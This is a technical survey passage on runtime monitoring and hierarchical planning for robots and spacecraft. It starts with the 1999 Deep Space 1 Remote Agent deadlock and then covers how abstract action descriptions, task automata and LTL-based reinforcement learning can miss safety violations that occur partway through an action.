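At 11:04 Pacific time on 17 May 1999, telemetry confirmed that the Remote Agent was in control of Deep Space 1. It made a plan, then made another when it could not switch off the camera, a fault the operators had simulated. It also photographed asteroids and started the ion engine. At about seven the next morning, the team noticed that the agent had not commanded the engine to stop; its executive was stuck.

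Two of the Remote Agent's processes were each waiting for an event from the other. The first ran a loop that tested a counter, waited for event A if the counter had not changed, and then sent event B. The second could not send A again until it received B. In flight, A arrived after the test but before the wait, so the first process missed it and waited for another. It never sent B, so the second process never sent another A.

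This deadlock had the same structure as the daemon's lost signal, a test and a wait with no critical section around them, but it occurred in a different part of the executive. The daemon's bug could leave a task running after a property had broken, until the next change woke the daemon. The flight bug did not involve a broken property, and neither process could wake the other. The 1997 analysis had ended before the programmers wrote the code that failed in flight, so SPIN had never checked that code.

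The spacecraft stayed healthy. Rayman (1999) explains in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that the engine shut off through a back-up command that the Remote Agent had issued when it switched the engine on. That command needed no further action from the deadlocked executive. Operators could also disable the whole experiment with a single command.

More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed the deadlock. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the two processes had run the same race thousands of times on the ground without deadlocking. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If there were 3,000 such races, the absence of a deadlock would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, another thousand races would have a 63% chance of at least one failure. The calculation also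 assumes that timing in flight was like timing on the ground, although the order in which processes run can change with the operating system and whatever else the computer is doing.

After the failure, Havelund and colleagues tested how quickly their methods could find the bug. Some of the group read the executive's code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others modelled part of it in Java, and a model checker found the deadlock less than two days after the start. It helped that they knew the failure involved communication between two processes, and that members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997.

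The Remote Agent team wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. They let the Remote Agent run a new six-hour scenario on Friday without the fix, judging that the bug was very unlikely to recur in that time. It did not, and the run met the experiment's remaining objectives.

### Messages that never arrive

The Friday run lost an event in another way. As the ion engine was starting, a reading of its state was lost somewhere between the flight software and the Remote Agent. The Remote Agent stopped the start-up sequence, and its record of the engine no longer matched the real engine, though this turned out to be harmless. A critical section would not have helped, because the message never reached the process that needed it. Bernard and colleagues say that resending the readings at regular intervals could have prevented the problem,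 but the team had considered this beyond the experiment's scope.

Monitors for present-day robots can lose messages too. Many robots use ROS 2, a standard framework in which separate programs exchange messages. A monitor that subscribes to a stream of messages receives its own copy of each one, so it can miss a message that the robot's controller receives. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ros2probe* by dropping 10% of packets on a link that did not resend them. The intended receiver lost 9.2% of its messages and a standard recording tool lost 11.1%. These totals were similar, but the recorder missed only 9% of the messages that the receiver lost, about what chance would produce. Their own tool reads packets on the way to the receiver instead of requesting copies, and it identified all of the receiver's losses.

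A monitor can detect some lost messages if each sender numbers its messages. If message 8 arrives and message 7 has not, message 7 is missing. Numbering alone does not reveal the loss of the last message before a silence, such as when an engine changes state once and then stays in that state. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) therefore have each sender regularly report the highest number it has used. If the reports stop, the monitor marks that sender as unavailable after a timeout. The monitor thus detects a gap in the evidence within one reporting interval plus the timeout.

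Kekatos and colleagues also prove that a monitor sometimes has to answer "unknown". Suppose a violation consists of events on two machines, and an attacker can block messages. In one run both events happen, but the attacker blocks the report of one. In another run that event never happens. The monitor receives the same messages in both runs, so if it must answer "violation" or "no violation" by a deadline, it will be wrong in one of them. In fault tests with a robot swarm, their protocol never reported "no violation" during a violation, whereas a simpler coordinator did so three times.

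### How late a warning may come

The abort property says that the executive must eventually inform the affected tasks, so a daemon that took an hour would satisfy it. A monitor for a moving robot needs a limit on the delay. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) proves one for a monitor that regularly checks whether a robot's running software matches its specification:

delay ≤ δ + h + η,

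where δ is how long a fault must last before the monitor counts it, h is the longest gap between samples, and η is the time needed to report. Once the fault has lasted for δ, the next sample comes within h and the report within a further η. With values of 200, 100 and 50 milliseconds, the limit is 350 milliseconds, in which a robot moving at two metres per second travels 70 centimetres. The proof assumes that the monitor is already running, that its readings are exact and that the fault persists until the decisive sample. A shorter fault may go unreported.

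The daemon relied on signals, so it had no sampling interval. If it had also woken at fixed intervals, a lost signal could have delayed it by at most one interval plus the time for a check, even with the bug.

Frequent sampling uses bandwidth, which is scarce on a small aircraft. *Active Monitoring with RTLola* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Scheerer, 2025) describes a monitor that chooses which sensors to read. On a drone, it might read mostly the altitude sensor when the drone is high up and mostly the ground camera when it is near the ground. In tests on simulated drone data, this monitor detected violations significantly sooner than monitors that used the same bandwidth to read every sensor at a fixed rate.

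### Stopping an action that is already running

After the monitor detects a violation, something still has to stop the action. In *ROSMonitoring in Action*, Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) built a monitor for ROS 2's standard protocol for long-running operations, such as driving to a destination. They point out that blocking a robot's progress messages only hides them from the program that requested the drive, while the robot keeps driving. To stop the robot, the monitor has to send a cancellation request for that particular drive. If the monitor refuses a request before the action starts, it also has to send a proper refusal, or the requesting program will keep waiting for an answer.

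In one simulation, a wheeled robot carries a box five metres in its gripper. After two metres, a program sends a request to open the gripper. The monitor keeps the gripper closed, whereas without it the robot drops the box. The monitor also allows a drive to start only if the arm is in one of two safe positions, and it blocks new arm movements until the drive ends. It applies these rules only when a request arrives, so an arm that sagged out of position during the drive would break none of them. A Remote Agent lock on the arm's position would cover that case because it lasts as long as the task.

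The monitor added a median of 5.45 milliseconds per action for the shortest test actions and 16.80 milliseconds for the longest. These figures exclude the time needed to evaluate real safety rules, because the benchmark approved every message automatically. The benchmark also ran only one action at a time. If several actions ran at once, their messages would have to queue for a single connection to the program that checks the rules.

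## The angelic planner: what a high-level action's description leaves out

A runtime monitor can react to a violation only while the action is running. A planner could rule the violation out before the robot moves, but only if its description of the action covers the states between the action's start and end. Such descriptions are hard to write because a robot can carry out a high-level action such as "cross to the other wing" through many different concrete sequences of lower-level actions, called refinements.

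In 2007, Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed defining a high-level action by its reachable set, the states in which at least one of its refinements can end. They called this angelic semantics because the planning agent will later choose among the refinements in its own interest. Computer scientists call the choice demonic if an adversary makes it. Wolfe explains in his thesis, *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, that a planner needs to know whether a high-level plan works before it considers the low-level details, because a task like earning a PhD may take millions of actions at the level of striking a key.

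### Optimistic and pessimistic descriptions

Exact reachable sets are often too large to compute or write down, so the planner uses two approximations. The optimistic description is an over-approximation, so it may include states the action cannot reach. The pessimistic description contains only states the action can certainly reach, and may omit some. For an action h that starts in state s,

Reach⁻(s, h) ⊆ Reach(s, h) ⊆ Reach⁺(s, h),

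where Reach⁻ is the pessimistic set, Reach the exact one and Reach⁺ the optimistic one. To evaluate a plan of several actions, the planner applies each action's description to every state in the set it has so far and merges the results. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the optimistic set contains no goal state, no refinement can reach the goal, and the planner discards the plan with all its refinements.
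- If the pessimistic set contains a goal state, some refinement reaches the goal, and the planner can commit to the plan.
- Otherwise, the planner replaces one of the high-level actions with more detailed ones and tests the results.

Suppose a robot in a hall has to reach its charger in the north room. The action Cross takes it out of the hall. One refinement of Cross goes over a stairwell on a loose plank to the north room, and another follows a side corridor to the south room. A wall separates the two rooms. The action Dock drives the robot to the charger and can start only in the north room.

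From the hall, the exact reachable set of Cross is {north, south}. Its pessimistic description is {north}. Its optimistic description is {north, south, storeroom}, which includes the storeroom because the designers were not certain that its door is always locked. Dock cannot start in the hall, so the plan "Dock" has an empty optimistic set and the planner discards it. For the plan "Cross, Dock", the pessimistic set is {north} after the first action and {charger} after the second. This proves that some refinement of the plan reaches the charger, even though the planner has not examined any motor commands. If the pessimistic description of Cross were {south}, the plan's pessimistic set would be empty and its optimistic set would be {charger}, so the planner would have to examine Cross in more detail.

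After committing, the planner works backwards from the goal. Dock reaches the charger from the north room, and Cross reaches the north room from the hall. These are two separate problems, so if each action has 20 refinements, the planner checks at most 40 candidates instead of 400 pairs. With ten such actions, it checks at most 200 candidates instead of about ten trillion combinations.

### Upward and downward refinement

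The downward refinement property holds if every high-level plan that the planner accepts as a solution has a refinement that reaches the goal. The upward refinement property, its converse, holds if the planner accepts every high-level plan that has such a refinement. With exact reachable sets, both properties follow from the definition of a solution. With approximate sets, the pessimistic description preserves the downward property. The optimistic description preserves part of the upward property, because the planner never discards a plan that has a refinement that reaches the goal, though it may not be able to accept the plan yet.

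Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang studied an earlier downward refinement property in the 1990s. Their planners first solved a simplified problem that ignored some preconditions, then filled in the details. A hierarchy had the property if every abstract solution could be completed this way whenever the full problem had a solution. Some hierarchies lacked it, and a planner using one could waste a long time on an abstract plan with no concrete counterpart. Angelic semantics guarantees the property for any hierarchy if the designers supply correct descriptions.

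Wolfe added upper and lower bounds on cost, so the planner can also discard a plan that is certain to cost more than another. His algorithm DASH-A* combines these bounds with a way to avoid repeating work on similar subproblems. It can find hierarchically optimal plans, the best that the given hierarchy allows, exponentially faster than earlier algorithms.

### A valid proof of an unsafe plan

The proof for "Cross, Dock" is correct, but the plan breaks the safety rule if the rule forbids the plank over the stairwell. That plank is the only way into the north room, and no description of Cross mentions the stairwell, because the robot does not stop there. When the planner commits to going from the hall to the north room, it also drops the corridor, which is the only safe refinement of Cross.

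Adding a violation flag to the primitive model fixes this problem. From (hall, false), Cross now reaches {(north, true), (south, false)}. Dock then reaches only (charger, true). The safe goal is (charger, false), so a planner with accurate descriptions discards the plan. If the building also has a service lift to the north room, Cross can reach (north, false) as well. The planner can then commit to that pair, and any refinement it finds will avoid the plank.

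The designers have to work out the descriptions again. The old pessimistic description guaranteed that the robot can reach the north room but didn't cover whether it can do so safely, so it guarantees neither (north, true) nor (north, false). The old optimistic description remains valid if each room is listed with both values of the flag, which increases it from three states to six, but the planner cannot use it to discard a plan for being unsafe.

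Adding a flag doubles the number of states from n to 2n and raises the number of possible reachable sets from 2ⁿ to 4ⁿ. The descriptions need not grow that much. If the flag is already true at the start, the old description still works. Otherwise the description needs two sets, one of states the action can reach safely and one of states it can reach with a violation. A planner that never accepts a violation needs only the first set, and its designers could get the same result by deleting every primitive move into a forbidden state. The flag is more useful when the planner has to weigh violations against each other, but ten rules with a flag each can produce 1,024 versions of every state.

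A small set can still need a long description. The original angelic planner used a compact notation modelled on STRIPS, a classic planning language that lists an action's effects on each variable. If the description lists "the room may become north or south" separately from "the flag may become true", it allows four combinations, including (north, false), which no refinement reaches without the lift. This optimistic description is still valid, but it cannot rule out the unsafe plan. To do that, it would have to link the flag to the route, which is the kind of detail a high-level action is supposed to hide.

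Cost bounds are another fix, because cost accumulates along the whole path. If entering the stairwell has infinite cost, a plan with a finite upper bound on its cost must have at least one refinement that avoids the stairwell.

### When someone else chooses

If the planner itself chooses between the lift and the plank, one safe refinement is enough. But many robots pass an action such as Cross to a separate navigation program, which may choose the plank because it is faster. The planner must then give that program either the refinement it has chosen or a subgoal that includes the flag.

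The environment also makes choices that no program controls. A plan is then safe only if some refinement is safe under every outcome:

there is a refinement r such that, for every outcome e, the path of r under e is safe.

A single reachable set cannot express this, because it combines outcomes the agent can choose with outcomes that depend on the environment. Suppose a robot that takes the lift always ends in (north, false). If it takes the ramp, it also ends in (north, false), unless a gust pushes it into a forbidden area and it ends in (north, true). The combined reachable set is {(north, false), (north, true)}. If the lift breaks down, the set stays the same, but the robot no longer has a choice that guarantees safety. The planner therefore needs a separate set of outcomes for each choice.

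To act over several steps, an agent needs a strategy, a rule that selects the next action after each outcome. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) gives an example in which an agent drives between locations and attempts repairs. The agent has a high-level strategy that reaches the goal whatever the environment does, and at least one low-level strategy refines it.

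### Conditions before, during and after a task

Clement, Durfee and Barrett (2007), in *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination*, summarise each abstract task by its inconditions, which apply while the task runs, as well as its preconditions and postconditions. They mark a condition "must" if it applies however the agent carries out the task, and "may" if it applies only for some ways of doing so. A second mark gives the condition's timing, such as "always" or "sometimes". Their software derives each task's summary from those of its immediate subtasks, starting at the bottom of the hierarchy.

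Their main example is a factory with two machines, M1 and M2. The production manager has to make a part H, which takes two stages. Either machine can do the first stage, but only M2 can do the second. The summary of "produce H" includes these conditions on M2:

| When | M2 is | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Before | free | may, sometimes |
| During | free | must, sometimes |
| During | in use | must, sometimes |
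| After | free | must, sometimes |

Suppose the facilities manager wants to service M2 while production runs from time 2 to time 9 and needs M2 from time 6. Servicing also begins at time 2, and it takes M2 out of use from time 5 until the work finishes at time 7. The software reports a threat based on the tasks' inconditions, because each task must take M2 out of use at some point while the other may need it. The start and end conditions don't reveal this conflict, since both tasks need M2 free at some point and both leave it free. The threat disappears if the facilities manager finishes the servicing before production begins.

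The planner uses two tests to decide how much detail it needs. CanAnyWay is true if the tasks succeed however the agents carry them out, with any timing that the ordering allows. MightSomeWay is true if they succeed in at least one way. The planner accepts a plan if CanAnyWay is true, discards it if MightSomeWay is false, and otherwise looks at the tasks in more detail or adds an ordering. The angelic planner also sorts plans into three groups, but it accepts a plan if one refinement works, whereas CanAnyWay requires all of them to work. A plan that passes CanAnyWay therefore stays valid when someone else chooses the refinements, but a single bad refinement blocks acceptance until the planner excludes it.

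Both tests rely on summaries that lose some information. For example, every way of making H uses M2, but the software marks the precondition that M2 is free as "may" because it looks only one level down. Clement and colleagues accepted this loss so that the summaries would take little computation. They also replaced the exact MightSomeWay test, which could require an exponential search, with a faster one that sometimes passes an unworkable plan but never discards a workable one.

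Even a condition that covers the whole task can miss a conflict. Suppose two tasks each move a part with the same transport vehicle, and both have the incondition "transport in use". These conditions agree, so the software finds no conflict, although the vehicle can serve only one task at a time. Clement and colleagues therefore split each move into two halves. The transport has to be free during the first half and in use during the second, so two overlapping moves normally contradict each other. The software would still miss the conflict if both moves switched from the first half to the second at the same moment. One way to prevent this is to model the transport as a resource with a capacity of one.

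A description of an action's end state can leave out the resources used along the way. In another example, a Mars rover can take any of three routes between two points. Its peak power draw is between 4 and 6 watts during the drive, depending on the route, and zero afterwards, so a description of the end state would show no power use. The summary shows that the drive is impossible with 3 watts, may be possible with 4 and is possible by any route with 6.

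Clement and colleagues measured how quickly their method finds plans without conflicts. In the factory, coordinating only the top-level tasks took 1.9 seconds of computing time and produced a schedule 210 time units long, in which the managers worked one after another. A more detailed search took 69 seconds and shortened the schedule to 180 units. The most detailed search took 667 seconds, about 350 times as long as the first, and produced a schedule of 170 units, 19% shorter than the first.

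In 24 evacuation problems, vehicles had to collect people along single-lane roads without colliding. With a limit of 3,500 search states, the best method that used summaries found the optimal plan in 13 problems, and the best method without them found it in 12. For most problems, though, the search with summaries examined between a tenth and a hundredth as many states. In tests with teams of rovers, summaries helped most when all of a rover's movements used the same radio channel, because the software could merge their requirements into one. Without that shared channel, summaries often slowed the search when the solution lay deep in the hierarchy.

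*Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans*, a later paper by De Silva, Sardina and Padgham, derives summaries for hierarchies closer to those that agent programmers normally use. A 2017 addendum to the paper describes a risk in keeping only guaranteed effects, which is that the omitted effects may cause an unavoidable conflict. If one abstract action starts from p and guarantees q, and the next guarantees r, the two seem to lead from p to r, but the planner still has to check whether their other effects cause such a conflict.

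### Which situations have a high-level counterpart

The situation calculus is a logic for reasoning about change, in which a situation is the history of actions so far. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) uses it to relate a high-level theory of an agent to a low-level one. The paper maps each high-level action to a program of low-level actions, and each high-level fact to a low-level formula. For example, "delivered" maps to "unloaded and signed for".

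A high-level and a low-level situation can form a pair only if they agree on every high-level fact. From any pair, a high-level action must be possible exactly when its low-level program can run to completion, and the resulting situations must also form a pair. The high-level theory is a sound abstraction if every model of the low-level theory can be paired in this way with a model of the high-level theory, starting from their initial situations.

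This definition does not require a counterpart for any situation in the middle of a program. In the example that Banihashemi and colleagues give, an agent takes a shipment from a warehouse to a café. The high-level plan has three actions: take route A, take route C and deliver. One refinement has six:

| Low-level action | Shipment afterwards | Required high-level counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Take road a | at L1 | none |
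| Take road b | at L2 | after route A |
| Take road f | at L4 | none |
| Take road g | at the café | after route C |
| Unload | unloaded but not signed for | none |
| Get signature | delivered | after delivery |

Suppose a safety rule forbids taking this shipment through L4. In the high-level theory, "the shipment is not at L4" is true at the start and after each of the three actions, so the plan appears to obey the rule throughout. This can happen even when the abstraction is sound. Soundness guarantees that if a plan provably achieves some condition in the high-level theory, a refinement exists after which the corresponding low-level condition holds. It does not cover the situations the refinement passes through before it ends.

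A rule does carry over if the low-level theory makes a violation impossible. In the same example, the precondition for taking any road to L3 rules out express shipments. In a sound abstraction, the precondition of a high-level action must match the conditions under which its program can finish. The high-level theory therefore excludes the route through L3 for express shipments.

The low-level theory could also include a violation flag as a fact, which the mapping would copy to the high level. But in a sound abstraction, all refinements of a high-level action must have the same effect on every high-level fact. The plank and the lift both lead to the north room but leave the flag with different values, so an engineer would have to split "cross to the north room" into two actions. Every refinement of the safe action would then be safe, so it would no longer matter who chooses the refinement.

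The engineer still has to recognise which details affect safety. Banihashemi, Lespérance and Mancanelli's *An Incremental Method for Synthesizing Action Theory Abstractions* automates part of building a high-level theory, but the engineer specifies the abstract actions and which low-level ones to drop. An engineer thinking only about delivery may see a passage through L4 as a detail worth dropping.

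A high-level monitor has the same limitation while an action is running. To describe a low-level history in high-level terms, Banihashemi and colleagues take the longest initial part of it that consists of completed high-level actions. When the shipment is at L4, that part ends with road b, so the high-level account still places it at L2. If every low-level action belongs to some high-level one, the monitor can infer that another action has begun, but it needs the low-level facts to determine that the shipment is at L4.

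## The Logical Options Framework: events missed between labels

The monitor in the shipment example checks the shipment's location only when a high-level action ends. Many learning agents track their tasks similarly, with a small state machine that records which goals they have reached and which rules they have broken. If that machine updates only when an option ends, it can record a success even though the agent broke a rule partway through.

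### From a formula to a task automaton

Engineers often write such tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), the notation used for the Remote Agent's abort property. A formula combines named facts, such as "the robot is at a", with operators for time. Here F means "eventually", written earlier as ◇, and p U q ("p until q") means that q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it.

The set of facts that are true in a state is the state's label. The task "visit b, but never before a" becomes

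F b ∧ (¬b U a),

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Standard software translates a formula like this into a task automaton, a finite-state machine that reads one label per step. This one has four states:

| Present state | Label has neither | Only a | Only b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | a done | Failed | Finished |
| a done | a done | a done | Finished | Finished |
| Finished | Finished | Finished | Finished | Finished |
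| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

From Start, a label with both a and b leads to Finished because the formula forbids b only at steps before a. An agent that knows the state of the world and the state of the automaton needs no other record of the past to follow the rule. The violation flag is a task automaton with two states, "no violation so far" and "violation".

### One option per subgoal

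*The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a task automaton to choose among options. In the introductory example, a parent has to buy groceries, pick up a child and drive home without driving into a lake, but can skip the pickup if the other parent calls. The shop, the child and the home are subgoals, the lake is a safety fact, and the call is an event outside the driver's control. The framework splits the task's formula into what must happen and what must never happen. Only the first part becomes the task automaton, while the second becomes a set of costs.

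The agent first learns one option for each subgoal. The option can start anywhere and stops only at its subgoal, and its training reward includes a penalty for each forbidden state it enters. A planner then computes the value of each option o for every pair of automaton state f and world state s:

Q(f, s, o) = R_F(f) · R_o(s) + Σ T_F(f′ | f, L(s′), e) · P(e) · T_o(s′ | s) · V(f′, s′),

where the sum runs over f′, e and s′, and V(f, s) is the highest Q(f, s, o) of any option. R_o and T_o are the option's expected reward and its forecast of the end state s′. R_F is a weight, which equals 1 in the experiments. P(e) is the probability of the outside events e, and T_F is 1 if the automaton moves from f to f′ on these facts and 0 otherwise.

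The only label in this equation is L(s′), the label of the state where the option ends. The automaton therefore moves once per option, however many labelled states the option passes through. This makes the options easy to reuse, because a new task with the same subgoals needs only a new plan.

### A shortest route through b

Suppose a robot stands in cell 0 of a row of five cells, with b in cell 2 and a in cell 4. Each move has a penalty of 1, and going around cell 2 takes two extra moves. The task is the formula above. The option for a has learned only to reach a with as little penalty as possible, and entering b adds no penalty because b is a subgoal. The robot therefore drives straight through cell 2 to reach a, and the option for b then sends it back.

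| Cell | Label | Automaton in the plan | Automaton that reads every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Start | Start |
| 1 | none | not updated | Start |
| 2 | b | not updated | Failed |
| 3 | none | not updated | Failed |
| 4 | a | a done | Failed |
| 3 | none | not updated | Failed |
| 2 | b | Finished | Failed |

The robot irreversibly fails the task on its second move, even though the plan shows it completing the task in six moves.

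The basic version of the framework excludes this rule because Araki and colleagues allow subgoals only in the part of the formula about what must happen. The table shows the result of ignoring that condition. The route would satisfy the weaker task F(a ∧ F b), "visit a and later b", which does not forbid an early visit to b.

### Safety twins

For rules that do restrict a subgoal, Araki and colleagues propose a "safety twin", a second fact that is true in the same states as the subgoal but appears only in the safety part of the formula. The safety part becomes a separate automaton, which reads a label at every step while the options train. In the example, entering cell 2 incurs a penalty until the robot has visited a. The option for a learns to take the six-move detour, and the option for b can then enter cell 2 without penalty.

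Without the twins, a safety rule cannot change when the agent reaches a subgoal, because each option trains independently of progress on the task. The twins remove this limit, but training then has to cover every state of the safety automaton, including those that arise only late in a long task, and each option has to pass the current safety state on to the next. A new safety rule also requires retraining the options, although a new order of subgoals does not.

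The planner must also predict the safety state in which each option ends. Araki and colleagues write that the option's model has to learn to predict this, but their planning equation for the general case updates the safety automaton using only the label of the end state. Suppose a kitchen robot must not touch plates after touching raw meat until it has washed its gripper, and one option brushes against meat on its way to the fridge. A planner that followed the equation literally would treat the gripper as clean when the robot reached the fridge.

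Even with the twins, the agent can still break rules, because Araki and colleagues state that "violations are allowed but come at a cost". In their grid experiments, a move costs 1 and entering an obstacle costs 1,000, so an option will cross one obstacle if that saves more than 1,000 moves. If every route to the goal breaks a rule, the best policy still takes one, because never finishing has an infinite cost. Ending each run at the first violation would put obeying the rules ahead of reaching the goal, but the agent might then never finish the task.

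### What the experiments tested

Araki and colleagues tested the framework on a delivery grid, a simulated two-joint arm and a simulated arm that picks and places objects. The tasks included a fixed sequence of subgoals, a choice between subgoals and a delivery that someone might cancel. Once its options were trained, the agent needed 10 to 50 retraining steps to plan a new task, compared with about 50 to 250 for a variant that learned its high-level policy by trial and error.

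In the arm tasks, the framework trained about ten times faster than a method that learns a separate policy for each automaton state. Much of this advantage came from rewarding the agent at every subgoal, while the other method rewarded it only at the end. On the two-joint arm, the slower method eventually earned more reward, probably because it could swing through one subgoal on the way to the next.

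None of these tests included the failure in the table. Only the grid had obstacles, and no obstacle was also a subgoal. The fixed sequence required a, then b, then c, but allowed the agent to pass through b early. The main measure was total reward, so the results do not include a separate violation rate.

### Reading a label at every step

The slower method was a reward machine, a task automaton that also issues the agent's rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, update the machine after every primitive action:

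u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)),

where u is the machine's state and L(s, a, s′) is the label for the step from s to s′. In their main example, an agent has to carry coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. If it steps on one, the machine moves to a final state that pays no reward.

They also describe a version with one option for each transition between machine states. Each option stops as soon as the machine changes state. In the row of cells, the option for a would stop in cell 2 with the machine in Failed, so the violation would be detected.

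The stop comes too late to prevent the violation. Prevention depends on training, which gives the option a bonus for the intended transition and can penalise it for any other. With a large enough penalty, the option learns the detour.

Because the options belong to particular machine states, they are harder to reuse in a new task. Each option is also optimized only for its own step, so an option for fetching coffee goes to the nearest coffee station even when a more distant one would shorten the whole trip. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a version without options, which learns one policy over pairs of world state and machine state, converges to the best policy in small problems.

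Even a label for a single step can contain two facts. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) describes a crafting task that can begin with either of two materials. If the agent found both on one square, two transitions would apply at once. The paper rules this out by adding "and not the other material" to one transition's condition.

### One label for a whole transition

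A planner can also give each action a single label that lists every fact met along the way. Paden, Liu and Cullen (2018), in *Accelerated Labeling of Discrete Abstractions for Planning Under LTL Specifications*, do this for self-driving cars, whose planner chooses among many short trajectories computed in advance. The label of a trajectory e is the union of the labels of its states:

L(e) = L(x₀) ∪ L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ).

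Their version takes the union, over continuous time, of everything the car's body touches. If a pedestrian stands in the middle of a trajectory, "pedestrian" appears in that trajectory's label. This works well for rules of the form "never touch b", where the timing of contact does not matter.

However, the union does not preserve order. A trajectory that visits a and then b has the same label, {a, b}, as one that visits b and then a. From Start, the automaton reads both facts at once and moves to Finished. For the direct route to a, this is a worse error than reading only the end label, because the plan now treats the whole task as complete after four moves.

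A union also doesn't work for facts that must hold throughout. If a car leaves the drivable surface halfway and returns, the label still contains "drivable surface". The engineer has to name the opposite fact, "off the drivable surface", and forbid it.

The label also omits how long each fact lasted. An example rule from Paden and colleagues forbids a car from straddling two lanes for two consecutive transitions. This limits the number of transitions the car spends straddling, but not the time. The paper assumes short trajectories, which make all these losses smaller.

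A planner could keep the effect of the order without storing every label. For each trajectory, it would run the automaton from each possible starting state and store where the automaton ends:

| Automaton before the trajectory | After b, then a | After a, then b |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Failed | Finished |
| a done | Finished | Finished |

Finished and Failed never change, so an automaton with four states needs at most four entries per trajectory. If chance affects the path, each entry becomes a set of probabilities.

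### Conditions that hold until the subgoal

Another approach attaches the rule to the step between two subgoals. In *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) specify tasks in a language that allows statements such as "achieve a ensuring not b; then achieve b". Their method, DiRL, turns the task into a graph whose nodes are regions to reach. Each edge carries the set of trajectories that count as safe, and "ensuring not b" excludes every trajectory with even one state in b. They prove that a run satisfies the original task exactly when it satisfies the graph.

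DiRL trains a policy for an edge when the planner needs the edge's weight, −log P, where P is the policy's probability of success. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so two edges with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 give a plan that succeeds with probability 0.72. A run that reaches a by way of b counts as a failure, so the shortcut offers no advantage. But DiRL does not limit violations separately, so the remaining 28% of runs could be harmless timeouts or could all break the rule.

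In *LTL-Transfer*, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2022) apply such conditions to skills that an agent reuses in new tasks. In their example, an agent in a Minecraft-inspired grid world has learned to collect an axe and to collect wood. Its new task is to collect wood only after the axe, but its usual route to the axe crosses the wood. Methods that learn one policy per object and run the policies in order would break this rule, as the robot in the row of cells does.

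LTL-Transfer stores two conditions with each option, one that holds at every step while the option runs and one that becomes true at the end. It uses an option for a transition in the new automaton only if both conditions fit. The axe option does not guarantee that the agent will avoid wood, so the agent does not start the task. This is sound but conservative, because there is a route to the axe that avoids the wood. After training on 50 tasks, the agent completed over 90% of 500 new ones and never violated a safety constraint.

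### Avoidance as a hard constraint

In DiRL, a violation lowers the success rate in the same way as a failure to arrive. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. Its method, GenZ-LTL, breaks an LTL task into steps, each with a set of facts to reach and a set to avoid, and trains one policy that can handle any such pair. It treats avoidance as a hard constraint because an agent that visits b too early can no longer satisfy the formula.

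They define a function h(s) that is positive in forbidden states and zero or negative elsewhere. The safety value of a policy is the worst value of h along its path:

V_h(s) = max over t of h(sₜ).

The policy must keep V_h at or below zero wherever possible. Suppose h is 1 in a forbidden state and −1 in every other state. On a path of 200 states with one forbidden state, the maximum of h is 1, and saving steps elsewhere cannot lower it. The average of h on the same path is −0.99, which looks safe.

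The learning algorithm only approximates this constraint, using a penalty whose weight depends on the state. At test time, it selects the step that best balances the reward value and the safety value. If the agent cannot complete a step within a time limit, it tries an alternative while still avoiding the forbidden facts.

Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with four earlier methods on tasks none of the methods had seen in training. On the four hardest tasks with a simulated robot among coloured zones, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98% of runs and broke a rule in 1%, compared with 87% and 3% for DeepLTL, the earlier method with the highest success rate on these tasks.

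The difference was larger on tasks with no end, where runs lasted ten times as long as the training episodes. In one, the robot had to keep visiting a blue and a green zone while avoiding yellow and magenta ones. GenZ-LTL broke the rule in 7% of runs, compared with 39% for DeepLTL and 37% for GCRL-LTL, both earlier methods. The hard constraint in GenZ-LTL's mathematical formulation reduced violations substantially but did not eliminate them.

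### Refining a specification that agents cannot learn

A task can be logically correct and still be too vague for an agent to learn. A goal region might include a blocked room, for example, or a shortcut might be so narrow that the agent often hits its walls. AutoSpec, which Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) present in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, looks for edges in a DiRL graph where the learned policy does poorly. It then uses the recorded runs to change the task in one of several ways:

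| Change | Test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the goal to the part that agents reached | Goal includes a blocked room | 15% | 85% |
| Forbid an area around recent failures | Dangerous narrow passage near the goal | 30% | 75% |
| Add a waypoint | Long route through several rooms | 20% | 90% |
| Exclude starting states that led to failure | Some starts cannot reach the goal | 40% | 80% |

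AutoSpec can also add a route through another region of the graph when the direct route fails. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the refined task also satisfies the original, so the changes cannot weaken a safety rule.

In randomly generated buildings with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from about 20% to about 60% and its average computing time from about 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from, so it could not refine the edges that had no successes under LSTS, a learning algorithm that spreads its exploration over all edges at once.

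The proof also takes the labels as given. AutoSpec can enlarge a forbidden area after runs enter it, but if the labels do not mark a stairwell as dangerous, crossing it does not count as a failure, and the refined task would still permit it.

### When the labels are late or wrong

Reading labels at every step helps only if the labels are correct. Jothimurugan and colleagues assume that the software can test every condition in any state, and Guo and colleagues assume a known labelling function. On a robot, labels come from cameras and other sensors. Paden and colleagues identify this labelling as the main computational bottleneck in planning, and speed it up by running it in parallel on a graphics processor.

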